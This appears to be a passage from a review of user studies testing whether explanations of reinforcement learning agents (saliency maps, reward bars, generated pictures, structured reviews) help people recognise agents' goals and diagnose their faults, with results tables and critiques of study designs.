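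The reward forecasts ranked second because of a single goal. People identified the goal of losing lives 50.5% of the time, but their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. That clue would have disappeared if the researchers had instead given the agent a point for each life lost. To tell the other goals apart, people had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with the rules. For example, surviving earns a small reward at every step, while rewards for dots come one at a time.

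The sentence about the next action did well only for the agent whose goal was to survive, at 46.5%. This was partly because people favoured that answer, choosing it in 144 of 400 cases, whatever the agent's real goal.

With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the dot-eater and the survivor were hunting ghosts, that the ghost-hunter was trying to survive, and that the agent that lost lives was eating dots. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the features they think matter for a goal differ from those the network relies on. The evidence for a consistent misreading is weak, because if everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The results fit equally well with people learning almost nothing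 about the goal from the maps.

Of the agents in this study, the one that lost lives comes closest to having a dangerous fault. Even with the training clips, only 45 of 100 answers identified it. In another 28, participants thought it was hunting ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. It can be hard to tell from a move whether an agent has a bad goal or is pursuing a sensible one badly, and Towers and colleagues say that their agents did sometimes play badly.

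The success of the clips may not show much about explanation either, because a clip just shows the agent playing. No group watched ordinary video of the same length, so it is unclear whether picking a similar moment from training helped. The researchers also report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that the study had no attention checks after the opening questions. Clearer instructions might have raised the lower scores.

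### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Ranking the explanations by the ratings in the table gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the training clips, but they were right about half as often with it. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, though these came second for accuracy. They were confident in nearly half of their answers about SARFA maps, of which 24% were correct.

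Other studies found similar gaps between how people rated explanations and how well they performed with them. In the two studies by Septon and colleagues, participants were more accurate with reward bars than with policy summaries, but no more satisfied. *ACTER* (2024) tested a method that shows how a different sequence of earlier actions would have avoided a failure. People rated these explanations better on every measure than explanations they could not act on, and felt significantly more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.034). But they were not significantly better at identifying and correcting its failures.

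Gyevnar and Towers argue that people's ratings of an explanation show only whether they like it, and can change with the wording of the question and the kind of people who answer. They want researchers to measure what they call actionability, the ability of an explanation to change what people do. Their tests for people who debug agents include predicting the agent's next action, recognising its goal, and saying what would have to change in a situation for it to act differently.

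Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings, because comparing confidence with accuracy can reveal a danger that neither would show alone. An engineer who finds a saliency map confusing will keep looking for the fault, but one who confidently misreads it may stop and could end up worse off than someone with no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also say every study should include a condition without explanations, and suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as one. By that standard, the SARFA maps added nothing in the goal experiment.

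### Working out why an agent failed

Some experiments directly test whether people can diagnose an agent's failure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to diagnose why a simulated robot was failing to make coffee. The researchers had trained the robot in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed one object. Participants watched the robot go wrong and saw four snapshots of its attempt. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the surroundings should have looked for the robot to take the correct action.

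Participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. People with the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. The pictures helped with all four faults. The hardest fault to identify was the removal of an object that the recipe did not need, which was recognised by 27% of people with the pictures and 3% of those without. An agent would fail for that reason only if it had come to depend on an irrelevant object, which is the kind of reliance that saliency maps are supposed to reveal.

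This is strong evidence that the pictures helped people diagnose these failures, though the task suited the pictures. The agent failed because its surroundings differed from those it had trained in. Each picture came close to showing the training surroundings, so people could look for the difference. Ratings improved along with performance in this study. Participants with the pictures also reported more trust, which is odd if they were rating the agent, since it had failed in all four scenarios.

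*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies three explanations of an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forces some of its actions. The first is close to reward decomposition. It gives one Q-value for the task and another for the risk of breaking a safety rule, and it learns both after the agent's training, so it works on an agent built by someone else. The second is a graph that groups similar situations and shows which actions lead from one group to the next. The third adds the two Q-values to the graph.

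The researchers divided 270 people into nine groups. Participants saw an unprotected agent under attack and one with a safety patch, which replaces risky actions with safer ones. For each agent, they said what it would do in a risky state, why it had chosen its action and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also picked the safer of the two. The table's last column averages the results for three kinds of patch.

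| Explanation | Questions right, unprotected agent | Questions right, patched agent | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with both values | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

(The paper's separate figures for the three patches do not average to its 73.7% for the graph, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

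Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, although adding the values to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, where a warning matters most. For the patched agents, the gain was under four percentage points, with no significance test. With the values alone, one group picked the safer agent only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants had already watched videos of the agent failing under attack and succeeding with a patch when they answered the question about success, so it doesn't clearly test whether people can foresee a failure. The researchers also note that people could follow the graph to the final outcome. Because every group saw some explanation, the study can't show how well people would have answered after watching the videos alone.

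### Finding bugs with a structured review

Explanations may also fail because people don't know what to do with them. After-Action Review for AI adapts a debriefing method the US Army devised to assess soldiers' decisions. The reviewer goes through an agent's decisions one at a time and writes down what happened, why it happened and what should change. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues reported in *After-Action Review for AI* (2021) that people using the process were able to show that some of an agent's predictions were false.

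Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022) with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a game based on StarCraft II and looked for problems in its reasoning. The agent plans by searching ahead, and everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves it had considered and the situations it expected to follow. Bars next to each line of play split the agent's chance of winning among the ways the game could end, much as reward bars split a Q-value.

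The diagrams contained ten bugs that the researchers had found in the agent's real predictions, and the researchers exaggerated those that were too small to notice. In one, the agent predicted two new soldiers of one type when its opponent had a single building that could produce only one per round. In another, it gave one move a 99% chance of winning and an almost identical move a 0.1% chance.

| Measure | With the review process | Without it |
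|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were significant, although the one for precision was close to the threshold (p = 0.046). The process did more than make people report everything they saw, since that would have lowered precision. But it combined several changes, including extra questions, labels for the bugs and a rule to finish one line of play before starting another, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

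Both groups had the explanation, but people without the process found fewer than one bug in ten on average. The researchers had told them that the agent would lose, asked them to find problems and given them examples. Engineers checking an agent that appears to work would have none of these hints. However, Khanna and colleagues counted only the ten bugs on their list, so some of the participants' other reports may have described real weaknesses.

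AI specialists may do better. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), a team of experts and developers found flaws in a planning agent by checking a similar diagram against common sense, but this was a case study with no comparison group. The approach also needs an agent that makes predictions people can check, such as how many soldiers there will be next round, whereas a DQN agent for Breakout predicts only its future reward.

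### Known faults and unseen ones

In all these fault-finding tasks, people already had a clue about where to look. The students in the hint-pixel survey knew that one of two agents might be less robust, the coffee-making agent had visibly failed, and the StarCraft agent was going to lose. Recognising a fault under these conditions is useful for repairs. Before an agent is deployed, people need to study an agent that has performed well and predict which new conditions will make it fail, which is harder.

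None of the experiments on saliency maps or reward bars described here tests whether people can spot a faulty agent or recognise its goal. A few studies of other explanations come closer. *ASQ-IT* (2023) simulated a driving agent with a hidden fault by combining two agents. The first drove normally until a trigger, such as having a car directly above it while in the second lane. The second agent then took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight participants could search for clips that matched a description, and five saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. A study of 13 people can show little about accuracy. Participants also saw two videos of the collision fault before they were asked for its cause.

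*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies of this kind. In one, Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. Showing non-experts pictures of how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. In another, Frost and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of clips in conditions unlike those of training (distribution shift). This is the only study that the review describes as testing explanations under such a shift. Newer studies still tend to test predictions about the near future. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants predicted events a few steps ahead in a strategy game.

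The agents needed for a proper test already exist. Researchers could show people explanations of CoinRun agents playing normal levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and ask what each agent would do if the coin were somewhere else. Some of the agents would have trained with the coin in varied places, so that "it will ignore the coin" would not always be the right answer. Comparing these answers with those of a group who saw only ordinary video would show what the explanations added. The same design would work for Pong agents, with people asked what each agent would do if its opponent stood still.

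Rachum and colleagues propose to measure repairs instead. In their planned benchmark, an AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, and tries to fix the fault. The faults include a discount factor of 0.3 in place of 0.99, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a cooling system trained on summer weather and used in winter. The score is

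(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

where P is how well each version performs its task. If the broken agent earns 20, a sound one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. The benchmark then subtracts the score of a coder that had no explanation method. If that coder reached 0.6, the explanation contributed 0.15.

The benchmark's planned first round includes reward decomposition and may include saliency maps, but the researchers have not yet published results. They predict that at least one method will make the AI coder perform worse than it would with no explanation, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. The benchmark would make it much cheaper to compare methods on many faults, although an AI coder reads a chart or a map differently from a person. The coder is also told that the agent is broken, so a high score would not show that the explanation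 could have alerted anyone to the fault.
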